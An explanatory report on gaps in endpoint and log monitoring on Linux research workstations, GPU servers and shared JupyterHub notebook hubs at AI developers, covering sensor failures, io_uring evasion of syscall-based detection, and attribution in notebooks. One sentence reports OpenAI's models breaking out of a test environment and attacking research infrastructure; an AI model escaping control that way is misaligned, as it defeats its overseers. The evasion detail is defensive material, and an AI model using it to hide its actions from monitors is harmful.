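# Detection blind spots on Linux research workstations and shared notebook hubs

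## What does security monitoring record on a research machine?

Security monitoring means recording what people and programs do on computers and searching those records for signs of an intruder. Most organisations focus it on endpoints, the laptops, workstations and servers where people work and programs run. A company usually installs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on each one. EDR records activity, alerts defenders when the activity matches a suspicious pattern, and lets them intervene remotely, for instance by disconnecting an infected machine from the network. The component that collects the events is called a sensor, and the stream of events it sends to defenders is called telemetry.

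The arrangement suits a fleet of near-identical office laptops, where one team controls the software and most employees use the same few programs. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, customise their Linux systems, run unfamiliar code from the internet, move very large files and leave programs running overnight. On their machines, monitoring has three possible blind spots: an intruder's activity may leave no record, a record that nobody can link to a person, or a record that nobody notices.

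### One researcher, three machines

A researcher at an AI developer typically starts her day on the Linux workstation at her desk, which she administers herself. She has "root" rights, meaning full control, so she can install any package, replace the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and remove software that slows her work. Her home directory holds research code, access tokens for cloud services and an SSH key, a file that lets her log in to other machines without typing passwords. The security team may have installed a sensor on the workstation, but she can disable it by accident.

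Before lunch she logs in to a GPU development machine, a Linux computer with graphics processors, where she and a dozen colleagues write and test training code. Their programs run on it at the same time, and their home directories are stored on a network drive.

In the afternoon she connects from her browser to JupyterHub, a service that gives each user a notebook server on shared computers. A notebook is a document made of short blocks of code. When she runs a block, a long-lived process called the notebook kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel) executes it. She can read a dataset, plot it and upload the result without starting a new program. After she goes home, a training job on the GPU machine runs through the night, saving a copy of the model every hour and sending it to cloud storage.

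### What an intruder would want there

Credentials are valuable mainly because they give access to other machines. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an attack by a red team, a group that attacks an organisation at its request to test its defences. The team gained control of a Linux web server at a critical infrastructure organisation. From there it could read a network drive containing the home directories of hundreds of Linux users, and it collected 61 private SSH keys. Two of the accounts it obtained had root access to hundreds of servers. The organisation had switched off a default protection that limits what a remote administrator can do on such a drive, and it did not require passwords on the keys. Both settings are worth checking in a research group with shared home directories.

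There is a market for AI service tokens. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been stealing them for "LLM-jacking", the use of language models at a victim's expense. Such thefts can be fast. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a profit-seeking attacker who delegated the work to a group of software agents. A security team that reads its alerts once a day would be too late to stop an attack that fast.

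Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and unpublished research methods are the assets most specific to AI developers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the two. Someone who steals a weight file can run the model at once. A stolen training method doesn't provide a finished model, but it can improve every model the thief later trains, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The two also need different monitoring. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, and the files are large, so their theft should at least show up as a large outward transfer. A method may fit in a few lines of pseudocode, and research code sits on developers' hard drives, in documents and in chat tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore conclude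 that compromised endpoints are a primary threat to methods, though they matter less for weights. The experts they consulted worried even more about human sources, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference, which workstation sensors will not record.

Attackers also target research machines for their computing time. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), which draws on experience at US supercomputing centres, lists cryptocurrency mining alongside ransomware and the theft of data and models. Mining needs only the processors, so a machine that holds no sensitive data is still a target.

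### From system call to analyst

When a program on a researcher's workstation opens a file or connects to a computer on the internet, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the Linux kernel. Many sensors collect their events at this point. Some are small programs that the kernel checks and then runs through a facility named eBPF. Linux also has an older built-in recorder, the audit system, whose output is easy to follow field by field.

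SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit*, the documentation of one Linux distribution, describes the first steps. An administrator loads rules that name the files or system calls of interest. A component in the kernel intercepts system calls and produces a record when one matches a rule, and a background program, auditd, writes the record to disk. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* gives a worked case with a rule that watches the configuration file of the SSH server. A user tries to display the file with the standard program cat, and the log gains an entry with these fields, among others:

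| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| syscall | 2 | The program asked to open a file |
| success, exit | no, -13 | The kernel refused, for lack of permission |
| comm, exe | cat, /bin/cat | The program's name and its full path |
| pid, ppid | 3538, 2686 | The process, and the parent process that started it |
| uid | 1000 | The account under which the program ran |
| auid | 1000 | The account that originally logged in |
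| ses | 1 | The login session |
| key | sshd_config | The label of the rule that matched |

The two account fields, uid and auid, matter most for attribution, which means linking a recorded action to the person or program that caused it. The audit ID (auid) stays the same when a user switches to root, although uid changes. As SUSE explains, every process that descends from a login inherits that login's audit ID, so an investigator can trace an administrator's command back to whoever logged in.

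The network connection is a second system call. It needs its own rule and produces a separate event, with its own number and the destination's address. Neither event shows that the process sent the file's contents over the connection. An analyst has to infer that because the same process accessed the file and made the connection within a few seconds.

A forwarding program then copies the records to a central log store, so the evidence survives if someone with root on the workstation deletes the local log. Software there compares incoming records with detection rules. A rule for this case might raise an alert when any program other than the SSH client opens a private key and the same process connects to an outside address within a minute. An analyst then checks the login session, the parent process and the destination, and may phone the researcher, because something harmless like her backup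 script could have triggered the alert.

### Detection and prevention, host and network

Nothing in that sequence stopped the program. Prevention blocks an action and detection brings it to a defender's attention, and an organisation can have prevention without detection or detection without prevention. SUSE states that the audit system does not protect a machine from exploits. The critical infrastructure organisation in CISA's 2024 test had an example of each. Its EDR blocked the red team's phishing payload and raised an alert, but nobody read it, so the defenders missed an early sign of the attack. The red team then found another way in through a web server with outdated software, which the security staff already knew about. They had put a firewall in front of the server, but in monitoring mode, which logs attacks without blocking them.

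Monitoring also differs in where the sensor sits. Host monitoring runs on the machine and can identify the program and the account. Network monitoring runs elsewhere and records addresses, times and traffic volumes, so it keeps working when the host's own sensor is missing or broken. During the same test, the organisation blocked suspicious traffic from a workstation to an outside server but did not appear to identify which workstation had sent it, information that host records can provide. On the Linux servers, network monitoring was more useful. The EDR caught only a few of the red team's tools, while NetFlow data, which summarise connections between machines, helped defenders find the team's movements between servers. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on host-based tools.

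Network records also have limits on research systems. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* reports that notebook traffic travels in encrypted WebSocket connections, which challenge even the best network monitoring tools. Traffic volume can still be measured, but someone has to look at it. CISA (2024) reports that in SILENTSHIELD, a 2023 exercise at a US federal organisation, a fault in one of the red team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in a single afternoon, and the organisation's tools did not class it as anomalous. To establish how far the red team had got, the defenders eventually had to combine host logs, internal network logs, egress logs (which record data leaving the network) and authentication logs.

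### Four ways the chain fails

A machine may have no working sensor. CISA (2025) describes an intrusion at a US federal agency in which attackers entered through a mapping server in July 2024 and went unnoticed for three weeks. They moved to a web server that had no endpoint protection, and then to a database server, where EDR detected them. Comparing the list of machines on the network with the list of machines that send telemetry shows which ones lack a sensor. A sensor can also stop after installation. With the default settings that SUSE documents, auditd suspends logging when free disk space runs very low. A few saved copies of a model can fill a GPU machine's disk overnight, so the audit log should have its own partition, and an alert should go out when a machine stops sending telemetry.

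In other cases, the sensor works but does not record the event. One of the sample rules in SUSE's documentation logs only failed attempts to open files. It would record a stranger trying files at random, but not an intruder using the researcher's own credentials, who has permission to open her files. Defenders can close this gap with a rule that also logs successful access to a short list of sensitive files. Records may also lack detail. In the SILENTSHIELD exercise, CISA found that command auditing on the organisation's servers, which ran Solaris, an operating system related to Linux, kept the name of each program but not its full path or arguments, so analysts could not tell whether a familiar program had run from its proper folder.

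Some audit records can't be traced to a person. Elastic's *auditd manager*, which documents a tool for forwarding audit records to a central store, includes a sample event in which the login account and session are both "unset". Linux leaves these fields empty for processes that begin without a login, such as system services. The record shows only that something happened on a particular machine at a particular second. Services that start programs for many users can produce the same result, so this is a serious problem for JupyterHub. Attribution can also fail across machines. According to CISA, the critical infrastructure organisation had no central identity system for Linux, so its defenders had to query every host by hand to trace the red team's logins. Giving each person a single identity across all machines removes that work, and a service that starts programs for users should log which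 user each program belongs to.

Finally, a useful record can go unread or be lost among harmless ones. In the 2024 intrusion, the EDR detected the attackers' proxy tool on the first server on 15 July, but nobody saw the alert, and the agency did not discover the attackers until 31 July. CISA attributes the delay to a lack of continuous review and does not mention the number of alerts. In the SILENTSHIELD exercise, CISA found that some logging policies collected so much useless data that they slowed the investigation. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several warning signs before its own models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and before it found that they had attacked its research infrastructure.

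Logging more events reduces the number that are missed, but makes it more likely that some go unread. It also fills the logs faster, so older records are overwritten sooner. The default configuration in SUSE's documentation keeps five log files of 8 megabytes each and overwrites the oldest, which leaves room for about 65,000 file-open events at roughly 600 bytes each. A Python program that loads a large machine-learning library can open a thousand files before it does any work, so a rule that logged every file open could fill that space after several dozen program starts. On a busy GPU machine, that may take one morning. Forwarding the records to a central store preserves them, but someone still has to find the one that matters. A narrow rule on private keys, tokens and weight files produces far fewer records to search.

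## Why do endpoint sensors miss activity on custom Linux machines?

A rule that detects programs reading private keys works only if the sensor reports the events the rule checks. On Windows, sensors receive many of these events through notification routines that Microsoft built for this purpose. Linux instead has several collection methods, which kernel developers added at different times and partly for other uses. Each method depends on details of the kernel that researchers change when they install a newer kernel, a GPU driver or an unusual distribution (packaged version of Linux).

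### How sensors collect events

| Method | What it can record | Main cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit system | System calls and access to chosen files, with the login account | Slows busy machines and fills logs | Rules that all programs on the machine share |
| Kernel module | Almost anything the kernel does | A fault can crash the machine | A module that matches the kernel build |
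| eBPF program | Processes, files and network connections | Some processor time per event; lost events under heavy load | A kernel with the features the program uses |
| Security-module hook | Decisions on access, such as whether a process may open a file | Extra work at each decision | A recent kernel with the option switched on |
| File-event notification (fanotify) | Opening, changing and running files | In blocking mode, programs wait for an answer | A kernel option and a suitable file system |

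Microsoft stopped using the audit system as an event source for Defender for Endpoint, its EDR product, partly because of the system's overhead. The change came with version 101.2408.0000 of the Linux agent, the software that contains the sensor. In its documentation, Microsoft mentions noisy logs, conflicts between the rules of different applications, and kernel crashes on machines that make very many file and network calls.

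A kernel module is code that becomes part of the running kernel. *Hardening eBPF for runtime security* (Fournier) describes how the monitoring company Datadog compared the options for its sensor. Modules can observe or even replace nearly any kernel function, but infrastructure teams hesitate to run them because a mistake affects the whole machine. *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux* (Simpson, 2025) describes servers that crashed during container operations because a module belonging to Falcon, CrowdStrike's EDR product, corrupted memory. A researcher who loses an overnight training run that way will probably ask to have the sensor removed.

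Modules also have to match the kernel closely. Broadcom's *Linux Kernel Module (KMOD) update notification June 8th 2026* (2026) announces support for individual builds, such as 6.8.0-124-generic on Ubuntu 24.04. Such lists will not include a kernel that a researcher compiled herself.

Datadog chose eBPF, as Microsoft later did. The kernel checks each eBPF program for faults such as infinite loops, which removes much of the risk of a crash. A single mechanism also covers processes, files and network traffic. However, eBPF sensors still depend on the kernel version. A sensor attaches its programs to particular kernel functions, and Fournier reports that another build may have renamed a function, removed it or merged it into a different one. The kernel may also reject a program that needs a feature the kernel lacks. In either case, the sensor loses part of its telemetry.

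Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* adds that eBPF began as a networking and debugging tool, and that the kernel does not guarantee a program will run every time its event occurs. An eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack memory, while a Linux file path can be 4,096 bytes long, so a carelessly written sensor may cut the path short. To make such failures visible, Datadog's sensor tests itself at startup and reports the results, and it does not start if a minimum set of programs can't load.

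In 2025 the security company ARMO showed that sensors that watch only system calls can miss input and output performed through io_uring, a Linux kernel interface. Clark's (2025) *Detecting and Mitigating io_uring Abuse for Malware Evasion* announces a new rule for customers of the security company Sysdig that flags suspicious use of io_uring. It also says that Falco, an open-source detection tool, will soon observe these operations through security-module hooks, which sit at the points where the kernel decides whether to permit an action. TechRadar's *A worrying stealthy Linux security bug could put your systems at risk* reports that the developers of Tetragon, another open-source tool, did not regard it as vulnerable because users can configure it to watch other points in the kernel. RedGem's *Linux io_uring PoC Rootkit Bypasses System Call-Based Threat Detection Tools* reports that CrowdStrike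 released a fix.

InfoQ's *Linux Security Tools Bypassed by io_uring Rootkit Technique, ARMO Research Reveals* describes security-module hooks as the most promising long-term remedy. Buyers can ask vendors whether their sensors use these hooks and from which version. The hooks need a fairly recent kernel, and anyone who compiles a custom kernel can leave them out. Administrators can also disable io_uring where nobody needs it. Clark notes that Docker, a container tool, already does this in its default profile. Some fast storage software uses io_uring legitimately, so a research team should check before blocking it more widely.

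Antivirus scanners often rely on fanotify, through which the kernel reports file events to a program. In blocking mode, the kernel opens a file only after that program allows it. Microsoft warns that running Defender alongside another security product that uses fanotify may hang the machine. Microsoft makes an exception on Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and Fedora for fapolicyd, a service that lets only approved programs run.

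Defender's coverage also depends on the file system. Its real-time protection covers ordinary local disks and NFS, a common system for network drives. On Lustre, which many supercomputing centres use for large datasets, and S3fs, which presents cloud storage as a folder, Defender runs only scans that someone starts manually. For NFS version 3, Microsoft tells administrators to turn off "root squashing", a limit on remote administrators, because scans may otherwise fail. The organisation in CISA's 2024 test had also turned it off. Administrators can keep root squashing on by scanning the files on the storage server itself.

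### Support lists and GPU drivers

Microsoft supports Defender only on the distributions and versions it lists. For Ubuntu, these are the long-term support releases, which appear every two years. Palo Alto Networks' *Linux* also lists only long-term support releases of Ubuntu for Cortex XDR, the company's EDR product. A researcher who installs Ubuntu 26.10 to get a newer kernel is therefore running a system on neither list, as is a colleague who uses Arch Linux.

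Microsoft says that Defender may work on customised systems derived from a supported distribution, and it doesn't prevent customers from installing it there, but they have to test it themselves. Microsoft may not investigate a fault further if it doesn't appear on a standard distribution, and a fault caused by a custom kernel probably won't. A security team can reduce the testing by offering researchers two or three tested kernels that are recent enough for their hardware.

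Until recently, Microsoft's requirements for Defender described the workstation and desktop versions of the listed Linux distributions as unsupported. Sneddon (2026), in *Microsoft Defender for Linux desktops enters public preview*, reports that this changed in October 2026. Microsoft's reason was that more developers were using Linux desktops, which attackers target and IT departments easily overlook. By December, Microsoft's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Updates & Release Notes*, listed desktops as supported, with the same security functions as servers. An organisation that left its workstations without a sensor because of the old restriction can now reconsider.

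GPU drivers limit the choice of kernel further. NVIDIA's driver includes kernel modules, which have to match the running kernel just as a sensor's module does. A new graphics card may need a new driver, which may need a newer kernel. The person setting up the machine will usually prioritize the card, since she can't train models without it. The security team may not learn of the new kernel until the sensor has a problem.

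Updating a driver also replaces one module with another. Fournier reports that hooks attached to a module's functions disappear when the module reloads, and that Datadog's sensor monitors for reloads and reattaches its hooks. This probably affects few products, because most sensors attach to the core kernel rather than the graphics driver.

Endpoint sensors have difficulty observing computation on a GPU. They can record that a process opened the GPU's device file, but programs send much of their work to the GPU through shared memory, without a separate system call for each operation. The sensors therefore can't distinguish an approved training run from cryptocurrency mining by what the GPU computes. The GPU's own usage readings may help, provided nobody has falsified them.

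### Agents that keep running with reduced functions

A kernel update can disable a working sensor. Duke University's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)* describes a safe state that the Falcon sensor enters on Linux when the kernel supports neither of its two operating modes. The sensor then processes no events and raises no detections, but it still sends "heartbeats", short messages that confirm it is installed.

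Reduced functionality mode is much milder on Windows than on Linux. Falcon still monitors the Windows machine, though it loses some detections, and CrowdStrike usually certifies an updated Windows kernel within 48 hours. One likely reason for the difference is that a single company releases Windows kernels, while every Linux distribution maintains several of its own. Red Hat's *CrowdStrike Agent Operating in a Reduced Functionality Mode* concerns RHEL systems for SAP business software that CrowdStrike's console reported as running an unsupported kernel or in the reduced mode, even though they were still within Red Hat's full support period.

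A sensor in reduced mode still sends heartbeats, so an alert for machines that stop sending telemetry would not go off. A better check looks for events that every machine in use produces. A Linux workstation starts many programs in an hour, so one that sends heartbeats but reports no new programs all day is worth checking. Duke University's *Troubleshooting the CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor for Linux* gives a command that reports whether the sensor is in reduced mode, and an administrator can run it on every machine each night.

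To keep the sensor working, CrowdStrike recommends turning off automatic kernel updates and installing a new kernel only after the sensor supports it, which administrators can check with a CrowdStrike tool. But a kernel update may contain an urgent security fix. On a GPU machine where a dozen people run code from the internet, leaving a serious kernel flaw unpatched could be worse than losing the sensor for a few days. In that case, the team could install the update immediately and monitor the machine's network traffic more closely until the sensor works again.

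Microsoft's fallback preserves more events. If a kernel does not support eBPF, Defender switches to Netlink, a kernel interface that reports when processes start and end. Microsoft says that process events continue but customers may miss some file and socket (network connection) events. An analyst could still see that the researcher's backup script ran, but Netlink provides neither the file event nor the network event that the rule on private keys requires.

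If the Cortex XDR agent can't load its kernel module, the consequences depend on whether administrators have configured it to switch to user mode. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Agent for Linux* describes a kernel mode, which uses the module, and a user mode, which uses eBPF and runs on kernels from version 5.0. Both modes collect EDR data, but only kernel mode also checks the kernel's integrity, examines its modules and protects against local privilege escalation, in which an ordinary user gains root rights without permission.

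The agent also has an "asynchronous mode" for unsupported kernels. Older documentation from Palo Alto Networks states that in this mode the agent disables continuous event monitoring and stops sharing activity data with the company's analysis tools. Current versions offer only this mode on some old systems, including Ubuntu 14.04. A research group that keeps such a machine for an old experiment should assume that the machine's endpoint telemetry is poor.

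A faulty update can also disable the sensor or prevent its installation. *Microsoft a réussi à rendre Defender for Endpoint inopérant... sur Linux* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed two faults in its Linux agent in July 2026. One disabled the security service after a reboot, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Update Leaves Linux Systems Vulnerable* (ThreatCluster, 2026). The other prevented installation on RHEL 8 and 9 systems that enforce FIPS, a US government standard for cryptography. Researchers may leave a GPU machine running for weeks to avoid interrupting jobs, so a fault that appears only after a reboot can affect different machines at different times. The security team should first install each update on a small test group that includes a GPU machine, and reboot those machines before wider release.

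Sometimes only a defender's ability to respond fails. Older versions of Falcon, for example, could no longer cut an affected machine off from the network. Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10* traces this failure to changes in the kernel's checks on eBPF programs. A team that never tested network containment might discover the problem during an intrusion.

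### Root users, containers and exemptions

A researcher with root access can stop the sensor, and so can an intruder who takes over her account. On Windows, Defender has tamper protection, which blocks unauthorised changes to the security software. Microsoft is now introducing a weaker version on Linux. According to Releasebot, from December 2026 the agent detects unauthorised changes to its settings, files, processes and services, including changes by root, and raises an alert but does not block them.

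An alert may be enough for accidents, which are probably more common on research workstations. The security team can phone the researcher and have the sensor running again the same day. Against an intruder, the alert helps only if it leaves the machine before the sensor stops. Otherwise, defenders have to rely on network records.

Many researchers run training code in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs but use the host's kernel, so a sensor on the host can observe them. Palo Alto Networks states that its agent automatically protects new and existing containers on a server. Tracing a container's activity to a user is harder. When a researcher asks Docker to start a container, a background service starts it, so the new processes do not descend from her login session and their audit ID is unset. Podman, a similar tool, starts containers from the user's own session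 and preserves the ID. A team that prefers Docker can log which account runs each Docker command.

Some cloud services let customers run containers but give them no access to the host. Fournier says that cloud providers usually block eBPF on managed and serverless computing services. A research group that moves a job from its own GPU machine to such a service may lose its host telemetry and would need the provider's logs instead.

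Heavy workloads also create gaps. Fournier reports that sensors under high load may lose events or receive them in the wrong order, and may then assign a file access to the wrong process. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a stress-testing program makes the same system call about 1.7 million times in 20 seconds. Few training jobs are that extreme, but one that reads millions of small image files can still produce a large number of events. Trail of Bits observes that even starting a container can cause a surprisingly large burst.

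Vendors reduce the load by filtering events. With its default rules, Datadog's sensor discards up to 95% of captured events inside the kernel. Filtering is reasonable for known threats, but it limits later investigations. If defenders learn of a new attack technique in March, they can't search January's telemetry for events the sensor discarded.

Customers add their own exemptions when a sensor slows their work. Defender has antivirus exclusions and "global" exclusions, which also apply to EDR. If scanning delays a researcher's data loader, an antivirus exclusion for the dataset folder may be enough. Making it global may also remove EDR visibility of that folder. Each exemption should have an owner and an expiry date, and none should cover home directories, where researchers keep their keys and tokens.

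### What Defender does on Windows and Linux

Even a fully working Linux agent lacks some functions that the Windows agent has. The table below is based on a Microsoft comparison that predates the new tamper alerts, so the tampering entry also includes the December change.

| Function | Windows 10 and 11 | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Searching recorded events | Yes | Yes |
| Isolating a machine from the network | Yes | Yes |
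| Remote investigation session | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper protection | Yes | Alerts only, from December 2026 |
| Rules that block risky program behaviour | Yes | No |
| Blocking by EDR of threats that antivirus missed | Yes | No |
| Discovering other devices on the network | Yes | No |
| Automated investigation and response | Yes | No |

Defenders can search Linux telemetry and intervene by hand, but the agent does less on its own. An alert at night on a Linux server is therefore more likely to wait for an analyst, and in CISA's cases alerts went unread. Microsoft's isolation feature also requires certain packet-filtering options in the Linux kernel, which a custom kernel may lack.

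Microsoft is closing some of the gaps. Releasebot lists process memory scanning for Linux in September 2026, initially in a preview channel. But the feature Defender gained in October for finding AI agents installed on a machine was offered only for Windows and macOS, so security teams will need another way to identify the coding agents their researchers run on Linux workstations.

### Calculating coverage

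Suppose an AI developer's inventory lists 400 machines. An EDR agent is installed on 85% of them, and 90% of those agents work fully, meaning they send process, file and network events and are not in a reduced mode. Another 40 machines are missing from the inventory and have no agent. They might include virtual machines that a team rented with its own budget and a server that a researcher built from spare parts.

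The number of machines with a working agent is

400 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 306,

and the coverage of the whole fleet is

306 ÷ (400 + 40) = 306 ÷ 440 ≈ 70%.

The EDR console might make coverage look much better than it is, because it shows only the 340 machines that have an agent, 90% of them healthy. Measured against the inventory, coverage is 76.5%, which is still an overestimate because the inventory is incomplete.

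Of the 134 machines without full coverage, 60 are in the inventory but have no agent, 34 have an agent that does not work fully, and 40 are unlisted. Installing agents on the 60 listed machines would help most, raising coverage to 82% with the same 90% success rate. Finding the 40 unlisted machines and installing agents on them would raise it to 78%, and repairing the 34 agents would raise it to 77%. The repairs might be quicker if many of them require only a different kernel.

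The number of unlisted machines is the least certain part of the calculation. If there were 100 instead of 40, coverage would fall to 61%. A team can estimate the number by comparing its inventory with network address assignments, switch connection records and cloud bills. Defender's device discovery runs from Windows machines, so it may find few devices on a network segment with only Linux computers.

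It also matters which machines lack coverage. Suppose 110 of the 440 are research machines, and only 50 of these have a fully working agent. Coverage is then 45% on the research machines and 78% on the rest, although the overall figure is still 70%.

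## What can defenders see on a shared JupyterHub?

Even full sensor coverage would leave much notebook activity unrecorded. JupyterHub divides its work among several programs, each with its own log, and it runs researchers' code inside processes that may stay open for days. To find out who ran a piece of code, an investigator must know which program handled it, where that program's log went and which account it used.

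### From login to notebook

JupyterHub's *A conceptual overview*, a guide in the project's documentation, warns that other components do most of what people attribute to JupyterHub. A researcher's browser first reaches the proxy, the only part that accepts connections from outside. JupyterHub's *Technical Overview* lists the steps that follow. The hub, which manages users, passes her login details to the authenticator, which checks them against the machine's Linux accounts or an outside service, such as the company's single sign-on, and returns her username. The spawner starts a notebook server for her alone. The hub then configures the proxy to forward requests for any web address that begins with /user/ and her username to this single-user server. When she opens a notebook, the server starts a notebook kernel for it.

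After that, the hub has little to do, because it starts notebook servers but doesn't run them. If administrators run the proxy separately, researchers can keep working while the hub is down. The hub's log may show that she logged in at 13:05 and that her server started a few seconds later, but it will not show what she did for the rest of the afternoon.

### One cell, from browser to execution

Suppose she runs a cell (one of the notebook's blocks of code) that reads a dataset, computes an average and uploads the result to cloud storage. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) outlines the path between browser and kernel. With JupyterHub's proxy added, it has five steps:

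1. The browser puts the code into a message and sends it over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send at any time. Encryption normally protects the message as far as the proxy.
2. The proxy passes the message to her single-user server. By default, this part of the journey is unencrypted.
3. The server forwards the message to the kernel over ZeroMQ, a messaging system for programs. According to the *Jupyter security map*, the messages carry a signature, which prevents other users from submitting commands to her kernel, but no encryption.
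4. The kernel checks the signature and executes the code. Python opens the dataset and connects to the storage service through ordinary system calls.
5. The kernel returns the output over ZeroMQ, and the server and proxy relay it to her browser.

The table shows what each part normally logs along the way.

| Part | What it normally logs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | New and removed routes to users' servers | The requests it relays |
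| Hub | Logins, failed logins, server starts and stops | Everything that users run |
| Authenticator | Login problems, in the hub's log | Activity after login |
| Spawner | Progress and errors while a server starts | Activity after the start |
| Single-user server | Web requests with username and address; kernel starts | The code in the cells |
| Notebook kernel | Errors and debugging messages | Code, file access and connections |

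These logs probably won't record a cell that runs without an error. *Sharing accounts on TLJH*, a thread on the Jupyter forum, includes a typical extract from a single-user server's log. It has the time, the username, the browser's network address, the name of a notebook and the line "Kernel started" with a long identifier. An investigator could tell that somebody opened that notebook and when, but not which cells they ran.

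JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry* explains how to save structured events, which software can search more easily than ordinary log lines. JupyterHub records none until an administrator chooses a destination for them. The events cover actions on servers, such as starting or stopping one, but don't include code. They help establish who had a server running at a given time.

Two copies of the code may exist elsewhere. The notebook file contains the cells as the researcher last saved them, and IPython, the standard kernel for Python, normally keeps a history of executed code in the researcher's home directory. Both are useful after an accident, but they aren't reliable evidence against an intruder, who can edit or delete them with the researcher's own permissions. The notebook file may mislead even when nobody has tampered with it, because researchers run cells out of order and rewrite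 them afterwards. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025), a study of how people work in notebooks, needed a purpose-built plugin to record each executed cell with its code, session and time.

The hub's log also needs protection from outsiders. OSV's *CVE-2026-54338* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that versions before 5.5.0 logged the username from a failed login without limiting its length. Someone without an account could therefore fill the log storage. Upgrading removes the flaw. The hub's log should also have its own partition, like the audit log.

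### Why process records show only "python"

Many EDR rules flag suspicious programs. If an intruder on an ordinary Linux server copies files with one program, compresses them with another and uploads them with a third, the sensor records three process starts, each with its arguments. An analyst can largely reconstruct the intruder's actions from these records.

A notebook kernel can read files, compress data and open network connections without starting another program. JupyterHub describes the kernel as a normal Python process that accepts commands and returns output. The process starts when the researcher opens her notebook, and Python's own functions can then do this work inside it. The process records contain one entry, "python", from perhaps two days before the activity. Its parent is the notebook server, which is also the parent of every other kernel she uses.

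A sensor that collects file and network events can still record the path of the dataset the cell opens and the destination where it uploads the result. The rule on private keys from the earlier example would also still work, since it is unusual for a Python process to open an SSH key in either setting.

Linking a file read to a later network connection is harder. On a workstation, an analyst may infer that a short-lived program sent the file it had just read. A notebook kernel may read hundreds of files and contact dozens of addresses in one day, and it can keep data in memory for hours before sending it. A rule that requires both events within one minute would miss a file read in the morning and sent in the evening. For a short list of sensitive files, defenders can instead assume the kernel holds the contents from the first read until the process ends, and review all its outward connections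 during that time. Doing the same for every dataset would flag nearly all notebooks.

Some cells do start other programs. In IPython, a line that begins with an exclamation mark goes to a shell, the program that interprets Linux commands. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) shows a notebook from Google DeepMind whose opening cell installs packages with lines such as "!pip install einops". The sensor would record the kernel starting a shell and the shell starting the package installer, along with the package's name. JupyterLab, the current notebook interface, also has a terminal, and programs users start there leave similar records.

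If a researcher runs 200 cells in an afternoon and six of them use the shell, the process records will describe those six fairly well but may contain nothing about the other 194, except extra "python" entries when a library starts helper processes. Analysts should not treat the six as the suspicious ones just because they are visible. On JupyterHub, a shell that descends from the server process often means someone is installing a package, whereas on a normal web server it is a strong sign of an attack.

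Recording the code itself requires additional auditing inside the kernel or the notebook server, which has its own costs and weaknesses.

### How the spawner affects attribution

Knowing that a Python process read a file has limited use when 60 people run Python on the same machine. The spawner largely determines whether defenders can identify the user from the process record, because it sets the account and environment in which the notebook server runs. It also determines where the server's log goes.

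| Spawner | How it starts the server | Account in process records | Location of the server's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocalProcessSpawner (the default) | As a process on the hub's machine | The user's Linux account | The hub's own output |
| SystemdSpawner | Through systemd, the Linux service manager | Usually the user's Linux account | The systemd journal |
| DockerSpawner | In a Docker container | The container's account, often the same for everyone | Docker's logs |
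| KubeSpawner | In a pod on a Kubernetes cluster | The container's account, often the same for everyone | Kubernetes' logs |
| BatchSpawner | As a job on a computing cluster | The user's account on the cluster | The job's output file |

Activity is easiest to attribute when researchers have local accounts. LocalProcessSpawner switches to the researcher's Linux account before it starts her server, so the account field (uid) in an audit record identifies her. The audit ID (auid), which is useful for tracing administrators, usually doesn't identify her because the hub normally runs as a system service, without a login, and every kernel inherits its unset audit ID. If an administrator started the hub by hand, all the kernels may carry the administrator's audit ID, and an analyst who relied on it would suspect the wrong person.

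Many standard audit rules also ignore processes with an empty audit ID to avoid recording routine system services. On a JupyterHub server, these rules may skip every notebook. Defenders can add rules for sensitive files that filter by uid instead, and test them by opening a decoy file from a notebook.

When notebooks run in containers, the account running a process often doesn't identify the user. The Jupyter project's standard container images run everyone's code under the same account, user ID 1000. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose container keeps no user accounts and relies on whatever starts it to identify the user. The host's sensor can still record the container's name or ID, and the hub or Docker can supply the matching username.

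The kernel identifier appears in the server's "Kernel started" line and normally also in the kernel process's arguments. If someone has kept the server log, an analyst who finds a suspicious Python process in a container can look up its identifier there and find the username next to it.

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines in groups called pods, which it can start and delete within seconds. According to *Toolchain for Faster Iterations in Quantum Software Development* (2025), a user's pod lasts as long as her session and reserves its GPU even while the kernel is idle. Administrators therefore have good reason to stop idle servers quickly, and a common JupyterHub add-on does this. But deleting the pod also deletes its temporary files, and its logs soon disappear too unless they have been copied elsewhere.

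Network addresses become unreliable in the same way. Suppose one researcher's pod has an internal address until 13:00, and the cluster assigns that address to a colleague's pod at 13:20. An analyst who checks a 12:50 connection against the list of pods running at the end of the day would blame the colleague. The hub's log normally records which internal address it assigned to each user's route, so a central copy with accurate times shows who had the address at 12:50. A firewall outside the cluster may record only the address of the physical machine, which several users share. In that case, defenders also need connection records from inside the cluster.

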